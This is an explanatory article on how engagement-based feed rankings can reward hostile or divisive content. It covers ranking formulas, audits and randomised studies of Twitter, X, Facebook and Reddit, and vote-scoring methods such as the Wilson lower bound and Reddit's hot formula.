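# Negative engagement: why scores that reward attention reward hostile content, and how downvotes, controversy flags and tone rules correct them

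## How a score built on attention comes to reward hostility

Social media feeds, discussion forums and some automatic tests of chatbots score content by engagement, which is the attention users give it through actions such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing, voting or viewing. Negative engagement is attention that comes from anger, hostility, disgust or dispute. In a plain engagement count, a furious reply and a grateful one each add one to the total, so hostile, biased or divisive content can score well.

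A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform such as Facebook, TikTok or X chooses and orders for each user. Most large platforms order it mainly by predicted engagement, so two people who follow the same accounts can see different feeds.

A voting forum such as Reddit lets readers vote posts and comments up or down. Its basic measure is the net score, upvotes minus downvotes, which is the same for every reader.

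A chatbot metric is a program that grades a chatbot's replies so that developers don't have to ask people to judge each one. Some metrics grade engagingness, which is how much a reply makes a person want to continue the conversation. Developers can train such a metric on the reactions that comments received in a forum.

### Signals, probabilities and weights

Users engage actively when they decide to like, reply or share. Passive signals, such as watch time and dwell time (how long a user pauses on a post while scrolling), require no such decision and are far more plentiful. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos.

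Measures of attention are also easy to misread. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, Narayanan, again writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, welcomed the apparent absence of dwell time. He argued that it rewards trashy posts that people stare at but would never share. X, formerly Twitter, now includes dwell among the actions it predicts for each post.

Engagement-based ranking turns such signals into one number per item and sorts the items by it. The general formula is a weighted sum:

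score(u, i) = Σₐ wₐ × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the viewer, i is the item, a is an action, and Σ sums over every action the platform has chosen to include. P(a | u, i) is the probability that this viewer will take that action if the item appears in the feed. A machine-learning model estimates it from how similar users treated similar items. The weight wₐ sets how much the action is worth relative to the others. For durations, an expected amount replaces the probability. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) reproduces TikTok's leaked formula, which adds the weighted probabilities of a like, a comment and a play to a weighted expected playing time. X (2026) gives the same kind of sum for its "For You" feed, over fifteen predicted actions.

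The model learns the probabilities from data, but people set the weights. According to Milli and colleagues, employees usually choose them based on user surveys, their own judgement and A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. Scoring is only one stage in building a feed. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's comparison of five platforms, the platform first selects a pool of candidate items, then ranks them, and then assembles the feed, inserting adverts and spreading out posts by the same author.

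### Two posts about water bills

Suppose a residents' group gets two posts about water bills. One explains how to claim a refund. The other says that neighbours who cannot fill in a form deserve to pay. The model predicts that out of 1,000 viewers of either post, 100 will like it and 40 will reply. People reply to the refund post with thanks and to the insulting post with fury. With a weight of 1 on each action, both posts score 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14. The two scores would be equal under any other weights too, because the formula has a single term for all replies, whatever their content.

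In a more realistic quarrel, readers take sides and draw each other in, so the predicted replies double to 80, while fewer people like the post.

| Post | Likes per 1,000 viewers | Replies per 1,000 viewers | Score with reply weight 1 | Score with reply weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund advice | 100 | 40 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Insult | 60 | 80 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The posts still tie if a reply counts the same as a like. At any reply weight above 1 the insult scores higher, and at a weight of 10 it scores much higher. Whoever raised the weight may only have wanted more conversation.

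### Why platforms rank this way

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they need people to keep coming back. But no one can trace how showing a user one post affects their habits six months later. Engagement gives immediate feedback on every post, which, according to Narayanan, is why almost every ranking system is built around it.

The evidence that ranking by engagement increases use comes mostly from experiments with chronological feeds, which show posts from followed accounts with the newest first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles the public results, following a workshop with staff from seven platforms. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. *How do social media feed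 algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a longer trial during the 2020 US election, in which average time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

Retention, the active choice to return, is different from time spent. Several platforms told the workshop that retention was lower too, with effects that lasted for months or years, but nearly all the published figures are about time and views. The closest public evidence comes from X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to the chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 82% of those switched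 to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The switch raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Switching people the other way lowered the index by 0.06, too little to rule out chance.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of predicted engagement. The algorithmic feed in each was the platform's full production system, which includes many other terms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the engagement terms.

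The workshop participants thought that, of the signals in the formula, active, effortful engagement mattered most for retention. A long comment counted for more than a short one, and a repost with added text for more than a repost without it. Longer attention also counted for more than a click alone. In 2012 YouTube, which had ranked videos on clicks, added watch time to its ranking, and it reported that clicks fell at first but retention later rose.

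Facebook and Twitter have both used weights that follow this reasoning. In 2018 Facebook introduced a metric called "meaningful social interactions", meant to favour friends and family over brands and media. By Narayanan's reading of leaked documents, a reshare at first counted thirty times as much as a like. Facebook cut that to 1.5 times in 2020, after finding that viral posts were more likely to be harmful, and left comments with by far the heaviest weight. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed out that Twitter's 2023 formula likewise weighted replies far above likes and retweets. A comment looks like good evidence that the user cared because it takes effort, but angry people make that effort too.

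### The proxy problem

Platforms use engagement as a proxy for things they cannot observe directly, such as whether users value what they see. A proxy may track its target well enough until someone optimises for it. When a platform ranks an enormous pool of items by engagement, the top results include items that people often act on but value very little.

Milli and colleagues define the value-faithfulness of a behaviour as the user's probability of doing it on the item they would value more on reflection, minus the probability of doing it on the item they would value less. In their model of one user and two items, the weight that serves the user best is proportional to value-faithfulness divided by the variance of the prediction error, so a behaviour gets more weight if it reflects what the user values and is easy to predict.

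Suppose the residents would, on reflection, value the refund advice more than the insult. In the table above, a like then has a value-faithfulness of 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, and a reply has 0.04 − 0.08 = −0.04. The reply weight of 10 is therefore positive when it should be negative. In the earlier version, where each post got forty replies, a reply's value-faithfulness is zero, and so is its best weight. In a group whose members mostly reply to posts they value, a reply's value-faithfulness would be positive, so a single reply weight is unlikely to suit every kind of content.

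Even a user's own behaviour can be a poor guide to what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest was hoping the bowl would go away. The paper's model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self continues to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay on the platform. The paper treats the reflective self's preferences as what the user actually wants.

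Suppose, with invented numbers, that each item is worth 2 to the reflective self while interest lasts, that interest lasts for five items on average, and that the same time would be worth 1 per item elsewhere. Without any impulsive pull, the session lasts five items on average and leaves the user 5 better off than spending the time elsewhere. Let p be the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. Once interest has run out, the user sits through an average of p/(1 − p) further items, losing 1 on each.

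At p = 0.5, a session has six items, one of them unwanted, and the gain is 4. At p = 0.8, it has nine items, four of them unwanted, and the gain is 1. A platform that tested the second version against the first would see sessions grow by half and might well conclude that users were happier. At p = 0.9, the expected gain is −4 and the reflective self stops opening the app, which is how the model accounts for people who use a platform heavily and then abruptly quit. Sessions can also lengthen because interest lasts longer, which is good for the user, and session length alone does not show whether longer sessions come from lasting interest or from more unwanted items.

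Users can try to correct the ranking by changing what they click on, but this is hard. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers a listener who wants calm music for work but tends to let distracting tracks play on. If distracting tracks hold the listener five times as long as calm ones, the listener must accept them less than a fifth as often as calm ones before the algorithm does better by offering calm music.

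These models concern impulse in general, and Narayanan applies the idea to anger, with the example of a viewer who lingers on an angry video, enjoys it in the moment and regrets it later. Stated preference, meaning what users say they want, can reveal that kind of gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports one on Twitter, where users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected. Stated preference helps less when people enjoy a fight and would say so, and the harm then falls on the people they fight with or on everyone else.

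Producers also adapt to the score. According to a leaked Facebook document quoted by Milli and colleagues, political parties in the EU felt the change to the algorithm had pushed them towards more negative messages. Parties have an obvious interest in blaming the algorithm, but a former Fox News social media producer, cited by Narayanan, had no such interest and admitted to posting divisive material on purpose because it drew comments.

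### Four meanings of "maximising engagement"

A metric can be a goal in several senses, and arguments about whether a platform maximises engagement often run them together. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company target | What a team or the whole company aims for | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
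| Long comparison | Whether a team's changes over 6 to 12 months helped, judged against users who did not get them | Change in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Whether to release one feature, after a week or two | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking weight | Which item comes first in a user's feed | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A company can truthfully say that its target is retention and still rank each post by how many comments it will draw. Measures at different levels can also conflict. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, so a feature like that would pass a launch test but fail a longer comparison. Both tests may miss harm to society at large, because it also affects users in the comparison group.

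The following sections examine three corrections, all of which change the score itself. One subtracts negative votes and negative feedback, which is a viewer's signal against an item or its author, such as "not interested", a hide, a mute, a block or a report. Another penalises controversy, for instance with a controversy flag, which software puts on an item whose votes split nearly evenly. The third is a tone rule, which raises or lowers an item's score according to the emotion that software detects in the post, its replies or its reactions. EnDex, a chatbot metric from 2022, combines all three.

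## Testing whether a score amplifies hostile or divisive content

A ranking amplifies hostile content only if users see more of it than they would under a baseline ranking. A feed full of hostile posts is not enough to show this, because the user may follow people who post a lot of hostile material, and may follow them for that reason. Most researchers use the reverse-chronological feed as the baseline because it shows what a user's own choice of accounts would produce.

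Researchers have tested live rankings in three main ways. They have correlated the wording of posts with the number of shares, which requires only public data. They have run side-by-side audits, which compare the posts in a user's ranked feed with those in a baseline feed collected at the same moment. And they have randomly assigned users to different feeds for weeks or months, which is the best way to learn how a ranking affects people as well as their feeds. Platforms change their rankings often, so each result holds only for one platform at one date.

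### Correlations between wording and sharing

The oldest evidence comes from counting words in posts. *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks* (Brady, Wills and colleagues, 2017) found that posts tend to get more engagement when they use moral-emotional language, meaning words that carry both a moral judgement and a feeling. Attempts to replicate the work on emotional language have had mixed results. *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts also tend to get more engagement when they express out-group hostility, which is hostility towards people on the other side of a political or social divide.

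Even a solid correlation of this kind doesn't show how much the ranking contributes. Angry posts may get more shares because the people who write them have large and loyal followings, and they might get just as many in a chronological feed. Similarly, studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had believed that its recommendations led viewers there step by step.

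The correlation between hostility and engagement is still worth checking first, and a team can do this from its own logs in an afternoon. If hostile posts on a platform get no more engagement than others, there is no obvious reason why ranking by engagement would lift them.

Reddit's r/popular feed shows how misleading such numbers can be. It lists trending posts from across Reddit in the same order for everyone, so differences in whom people follow cannot distort the comparison. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (Chan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) recorded the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a random sample of 10,000 posts. The study counted a comment as undesired if a classifier rated it toxic or if it had disappeared from the archive, presumably because a moderator or bot removed it.

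In the first version of the paper, the researchers estimated the odds that a post near the top would still be there two minutes later. When the share of undesired comments doubled, the odds of staying in the top 10 were 16.8% higher, but the odds of staying in the top 50 were only 2.6% higher. The total number of comments mattered far more. When it doubled, the odds of staying in the top 10 were 84% higher. The researchers concluded that they could not rule out a ranking designed to promote antisocial content.

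The same model estimated that when a post's net score doubled, its odds of staying in the top 10 fell by more than half. Reddit is unlikely to demote posts for being popular, so the researchers suspected an influence they had not observed. The figure for undesired comments calls for caution because the same influence could have affected it.

For the version published in 2026, Chan and colleagues added a stronger test. They compared moments when more than 18.75% (the median share) of a post's comments in the past ten minutes were undesired with moments when similar posts had a lower share. This time they found no significant evidence that undesired comments kept a post on the feed for longer. A burst of comments of any kind did help a post stay on the feed and climb. Posts that climbed then drew more undesired comments, but only in proportion to the rise in all comments.

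On this evidence, r/popular rewarded comments regardless of their tone. This is less serious than favouring toxic comments, but it is the basic fault of a plain engagement count. Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, so the evidence does not fully settle the question.

### Side-by-side audits

An audit compares the same person's ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment. The person's choice of accounts cannot explain any difference between the feeds, because both start from that choice.

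*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a February 2023 audit of Twitter with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, covering the page so the user could not read them in advance. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the tweet author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

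The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations. An effect of 0.24 means the average moved by about a quarter of the typical spread of ratings in the chronological feed.

| What readers rated | Ranked minus chronological, all tweets | Ranked minus chronological, political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
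| Hostility towards the other side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wish to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

One of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because they thought Twitter would have tuned it to bring people back. Readers instead reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions in the survey. To check readers' judgements of the tweets, the researchers asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about them, and the results were in the same direction.

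An earlier version of the paper gives the main results as percentages. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. The ranking increased both, but most of the hostility came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so removing the ranking's effect would still leave more than a third of political tweets hostile.

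The ranked feed showed users more political tweets from the other side, so it did not confine them to their own. Tweets from the other side rose from 11% of political tweets in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one, while tweets from the reader's own side rose from 48% to 50%. Readers liked the other side less after seeing the ranked feed.

#### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

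The researchers also built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader had said they wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the reader was indifferent and −1 if the reader did not want to see them. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's ranked feed, and contained less out-group hostility.

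Nearly all of the drop in hostile tweets came from tweets that attacked the reader's own side, which makes the improvement less impressive. Tweets that attacked the other side stayed about as common as before. Readers objected to insults against their own side but did not mind insults against others. The fall in partisan content came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the other side, so the less hostile feed was also closer to an echo chamber. Readers' feelings about the two sides were not significantly different from those under Twitter's own ranking.

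Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The experiment also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other side that readers would accept.

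Ranking by stated preference may not always have this drawback. In work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which the audit cites as a contrast, it reduced people's exposure to their own group. Those groups were racial and religious, though, and people may favour their own party on reflection when they would not favour their own race.

#### What a snapshot leaves out

The audit has the usual weaknesses of a volunteer sample. Of the participants, 53% were between 18 and 34, and 56% were Democrats. They also had to read and rate every tweet, whereas real users would have scrolled past some.

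More fundamentally, the ranking also affects the chronological feed used as the baseline. Over months, people follow accounts they found through the ranked feed, and writers learn what the ranking rewards. If these changes have already made the chronological feed more hostile, comparing the two feeds will understate the ranking's total effect.

### X's feed and users' own values

An audit can also compare a feed with its readers' values. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) did this for 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Each participant filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists 19 values, including tradition, caring and personal security. A language model fine-tuned on human ratings labelled the values expressed in posts. The researchers looked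 only at posts from accounts the participant followed, and asked which of these the "For You" ranking was more likely to show.

They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order and −1 if one list reverses the other. The average correlation was 0.30 between people's own values and those in the posts available from accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their own values and those the ranking amplified. The mismatch with the amplified values was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

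Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation based on replies. People liked and reposted content that matched their values. The correlation for reposts was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans, while for replies it was −0.07 and 0.06. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement, but the formula Twitter published in 2023 could weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they dislike would therefore see more of them, and arguing with those would bring still more.

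This is plausible and fits the arithmetic of the two posts about water bills, but the study does not test it, because nobody changed the reply weight. The engagement data with value labels cover 961 actions by 149 people. If replies made up the same 6.8% of those actions, the figures for replies are based on roughly 65 of them. The 27-fold weight dates from the year before the feeds were collected, and X may have changed it in between.

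Values can also clash without hostility. A gentle post in praise of tradition counts as a mismatch for a reader who ranks tradition last. The ranking tended to promote posts about rule-following, security and tradition, and to demote posts about caring and concern for others. That is a slant in values, and it doesn't measure how angry the posts were.

Press coverage in August 2026 presented this paper as a study of ragebait (posts that provoke angry replies). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) did note that the study was observational. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the work, stated that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper does not show that, since likes and reposts followed people's values and only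 replies departed from them.

The best support for the reply mechanism comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the 404 Media story, he said that predicting replies had been the largest cause of ragebait in the feed, and that X knew it. He also said that in July 2026 X multiplied the reply term by 15 for posts by a user's friends, and ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. An audit comparing the feed before and after that change could check his claim. If he is right, a reply can be a good or bad signal depending on whose post it answers.

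### Assigning users to feeds at random

To find out whether using a ranked feed for weeks changes people, researchers have to assign the feed at random, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their seven-week experiment on X in the summer of 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so random assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

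The researchers analysed participants by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they stuck to it. This preserves the benefit of random assignment, because people who don't stick to their feed probably differ from those who do, but it tends to understate the feed's effect. About 85% said they had complied always or most of the time.

Switching the algorithm on moved political opinion to the right. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one, did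 not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on opinions. This part of the experiment had about 3,760 people, compared with about 1,200 in the other part, so a small sample cannot explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts that people follow. Participants who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher even in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow and read the accounts it led them to.

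The results could also reflect differences between the two groups of users. People on the chronological feed had made the effort to choose it, and they were slightly older and more educated than the others. The results held up when the researchers reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but people who make that choice may also differ in ways that surveys don't measure, such as how much they like to be in control.

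The experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm amplified hostile content, because the researchers labelled posts by political leaning and type of account but not by hostility. According to data from the extension that captured participants' feeds, the algorithm cut posts by news organisations by 58% and raised posts by political activists by 27%. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 722 comments on average, against 145 in the chronological feed. The data do not show whether activists were angrier than news organisations or whether the posts with many comments were quarrels, though both may well be true.

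Randomly assigning individuals to different feeds also doesn't measure a ranking's effects on the platform as a whole. Changing the feed for a few thousand people does not change what everyone else posts. If a ranking does harm by leading people to write nastier posts, the control group reads those posts too.

### Feedback between the ranking and its users

*Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) studies some of that missing part with a model of a platform that ranks news articles by popularity. An article's popularity depends on what earlier users did with the same ranking. Each user and article has a position on a line, say from left to right, and the truth lies near the middle.

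One round of the model works like this:

1. A user sees the ranked list and clicks on an article. Users are more likely to click on articles near the top, and most prefer articles from their own side.
2. After reading, the user may highlight the article, which stands for a like or a share. Users highlight only articles close to their own position, and users with more extreme positions are more likely to highlight at all.
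3. A click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a click followed by a highlight adds 1 + η. The platform chooses η, the extra weight on a highlight.
4. The platform re-sorts the list by popularity, and the next user arrives.

The second step produces the result. In the simplest version of the model, a user who is z standard deviations from the middle is an active highlighter with probability 1 − exp(−z²/2). That is 0 in the exact middle, 39% at one standard deviation and 86% at two. The number of active highlighters at each position is this probability times the number of users there, which falls with distance from the middle. That number is highest about 1.2 standard deviations out on both sides, with a dip in between.

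After many rounds, the share of clicks that goes to articles at position y is approximately proportional to

(1 + η × h(y)) × f(y)

where f(y) is the supply of articles at that position and h(y) is the number of highlights such an article can expect per click, before any effect of ranking. At η = 0 clicks simply follow supply. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that a moderate article gets 2 highlights per 100 clicks and an extreme one gets 10. With η = 1 the first factor is 1.02 for the moderate article and 1.10 for the extreme one, which hardly matters. With η = 100 the factors are 3 and 11.

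In the paper's simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6. The measure of polarization, based on the gap between what the two sides read, rose from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that measured only engagement would count the change as a success.

Every highlight in this model is sincere approval, but the feed still drifts to the extremes because the people who approve most actively are not typical. A platform could stop counting angry replies and still have this problem. The model doesn't cover people who reply to posts because they hate them, so it can't replace a test of hostile replies.

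#### Experiments on the loop

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, including Germano and Gómez, tested the model on real people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026). In a first experiment, in May and June 2025, 432 Americans each saw randomly ordered lists of ten news articles. The articles ranged from far left to far right and covered gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Participants picked one article from each list, read it, and said whether they would like or share it.

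The data supported the model's assumptions. Each step up the list made a click about 9% more likely, so an article at the top was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the same article at the bottom. People favoured articles that matched their own position. After reading, about half of the people at either extreme would have liked or shared the article, compared with 30% to 40% of moderates and centrists.

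In the second experiment, 1,534 people used lists that changed as they clicked. Some lists counted only clicks and were the same for everyone. Others gave a highlight 100 times the weight of a click and were personalised, so that left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers each saw a list shaped by their own group. On the personalised lists, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side. Centrist articles lost 15% to 20% of their clicks. Centrist readers' clicks did not change significantly.

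Article rankings changed more than clicks did. For right-leaning readers, far-right articles rose from an average position of 7.7 out of 10 to 3.2.

The experiment always changed the weight on highlights and personalisation together, so it cannot show how much of this came from the weight on highlights. In the team's simulations, both had an effect, and personalisation had the larger one. There were only three lists for each topic and condition, and clicks on a list depend on earlier clicks, so the effective sample is smaller than 1,534. The overall pattern held when the researchers grouped neighbouring clicks to allow for this dependence, though the rise in extremism was not significant for climate change, and polarization did not rise for gender policy.

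In 2018, Facebook introduced "meaningful social interactions" for everyone at once, which created something like a full-scale test. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, Germano and colleagues compared people who got political news from the internet, and from Facebook in particular, with people who did not. After the change, the first group became more likely to report extreme positions and felt more hostile to the other side, relative to the second. The comparison controls for anything that affected both groups equally, but not for events that mainly affected people online, and both countries held national elections that year.

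### Meta's 2020 experiments

The largest body of contrary evidence comes from randomised experiments that academics ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In a three-month trial, Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed changed what people saw, but they detected no effect on polarization or other political attitudes.

On both platforms, the chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil content. So the feed that most audits treat as a neutral baseline did better on one measure of harm and worse on another. A likely reason for the increase in untrustworthy sources is that production rankings include terms that demote them, and a chronological feed drops those terms along with the rest.

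A parallel experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. As Germano and colleagues summarise it, people spent less time on the site, saw more from moderate news sources and clicked less on partisan news. Their attitudes did not change either.

These results contradict the Twitter audit less directly than they might seem to. The audit measured what was in the feed and how readers felt about the other side seconds after reading one tweet, while the Meta experiments measured settled attitudes after weeks or months. A tweet can leave someone annoyed with their opponents for a minute and have no effect months later. The studies are most comparable on the tone of the posts, and there they agree, since Facebook's ranked feed was less civil than its chronological one and Twitter's was angrier.

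The experiment on X suggests another reason for the null result. The Meta researchers switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years. On X, switching it off didn't change opinions either, but switching it on did. If the same holds on Facebook, the 2020 experiment came too late to measure any effect the ranking had already had on its users, because they had already followed the accounts it promoted.

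It is also possible that Facebook's feed in 2020 really had little effect on attitudes and X's in 2023 had more. The platforms had different owners, users and mixes of content, and X had an unusually large share of political posts. Affective polarization did not change in either experiment, which may mean that feelings about parties are too firmly set to shift in two or three months. However, experiments that reorder posts within X's feed by their hostility have changed it.

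Both experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, while publishers and politicians kept writing for the ranking that everyone else had. Germano and colleagues think this is why they find an effect of Facebook's 2018 change, which reached the whole population, while the 2020 experiments found none. Their argument is reasonable, but it would explain away almost any null result from an experiment on individuals. Comparisons of whole populations are also the most likely to be confounded by other things happening at the same time.

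There is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking increased the amount of angry and hostile content in Twitter feeds in early 2023, and evidence from Facebook in 2020 points the same way. So far, there is only weak evidence that this makes people more hostile in any lasting way.

### Testing a ranking from the inside

Outside researchers can compare only whole feeds, because they don't have access to the weights. A team that runs the ranking can take a sample of users and score the same candidate posts twice, once with the live weights and once with the reply weight set to zero. It can then ask readers to rate the hostility of the posts that enter or leave the top ten, without changing any user's real feed. Any difference in hostility comes from the reply term alone, which none of the audits could isolate.

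Published studies suggest asking readers whom each post attacks, because the stated-preference feed on Twitter looked successful only when attacks on the reader's side were counted together with attacks on the other side. The studies also suggest asking readers whether they want to see each post, since a ranking can do well on that question overall but badly on political posts. The test should also measure unreliable sources separately, because a change that improves civility may otherwise bring in falsehoods unnoticed.

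If the audit finds a difference, a randomised test can show whether it matters to people. The test should include new users who have never had the current ranking, because long-standing users may already follow the accounts it favours. On a platform with separate communities, the team can also assign whole communities to one ranking or the other. Writers and readers in a community would then face the same incentives, so the test would pick up some of the change in what writers choose to post.

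## Subtracting downvotes: the formulas and how people respond

A downvote lets readers record disapproval that software can subtract from a score. Forums use different formulas to combine upvotes and downvotes, and the choice of formula can reverse the order of two comments.

### Turning votes into a score

The blog post *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* compares a comment with 4,500 upvotes and 4,000 downvotes to one with 400 upvotes and no downvotes. Nearly half the people who voted on the first comment downvoted it.

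The net score is U − D, where U is the number of upvotes and D is the number of downvotes. The disputed comment scores 500 and the unopposed one scores 400, so the disputed comment ranks first. Subtraction does narrow its lead, which would be 4,500 to 400 on upvotes alone. But a comment with enough upvotes can still rank high despite a great many downvotes. *How Not To Sort By Average Rating* (Miller, 2009) therefore lists net score as the first wrong way to rank things. The chatbot metric EnDex also uses net scores.

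Miller's second wrong way is the share of upvotes, U / (U + D). It ranks our two comments correctly, at 0.53 and 1, but works badly when a comment has few votes. A comment whose only vote is an upvote also has a share of 1, so it ties with the comment that 400 people liked and beats one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

Miller's own recommendation is a lower confidence bound, which the statistician Edwin Wilson worked out in 1927. The method treats the votes so far as a sample of the votes an item would get if everyone voted. It then estimates a share of upvotes that the item's true share probably exceeds. An item with few votes gets a low estimate because its true share could be almost anything. The formula is:

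lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here n is the number of votes, p is the share of upvotes, and z sets the degree of caution. Reddit adopted this formula in 2009 for its "best" ordering of comments. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) rewrites Reddit's code for other programmers. Reddit's code sets z to about 1.28, so the true share should be above the bound about 90% of the time.

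For an item with no downvotes, the formula simplifies to n / (n + z²). The unopposed comment scores 400 / 401.64, or 0.996, while a comment with a single upvote scores only 0.38. The disputed comment scores 0.52, barely below its raw share of 0.53, because a share based on 8,500 votes has little uncertainty. A new comment with two upvotes and no downvotes ranks above it, with a score of 0.55.

The cartoonist Randall Munroe explained the new ordering to Reddit's users with a smaller example, which Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) reprints. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote can rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. With Reddit's value of z, their lower bounds are 0.74 and 0.59. Sorting by net score would put the second comment first, with 20 points to the other's 9.

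Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, considered the lower bound but kept net score. It had fewer votes than Reddit, and its questions rarely got more than 30 answers, so readers could look through all of them. Downvoting there takes some reputation from the voter, which probably keeps downvotes rare. The site also worried that readers would be confused to see an answer with a lower score above one with a higher score, which is a real drawback if the page displays net scores but sorts by something else.

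### Adding the age of a post

Reddit's "hot" ordering, which it uses for posts, has to balance votes against freshness. Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, gives it in this form:

hot = s × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t / 45,000

The sign s is 1 if the net score is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The time t is the number of seconds from a fixed moment in December 2005 to when the user submitted the post. A post's time term never changes, but newer posts have higher ones, so older posts sink.

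Because of the logarithm, raising the net score from 10 to 100 adds as much as raising it from 1 to 10. Each tenfold increase is worth 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours. *Sorting*, mitodl's guide for developers, explains that a post needs ten times the net score to keep up with one submitted 12.5 hours later.

If our two comments were posts, their vote terms would be 2.70 for the disputed one and 2.60 for the unopposed one. The disputed post would rank first unless the other was at least 73 minutes newer. The logarithm narrows the gap between their scores but doesn't change their order, because it is applied to the net score.

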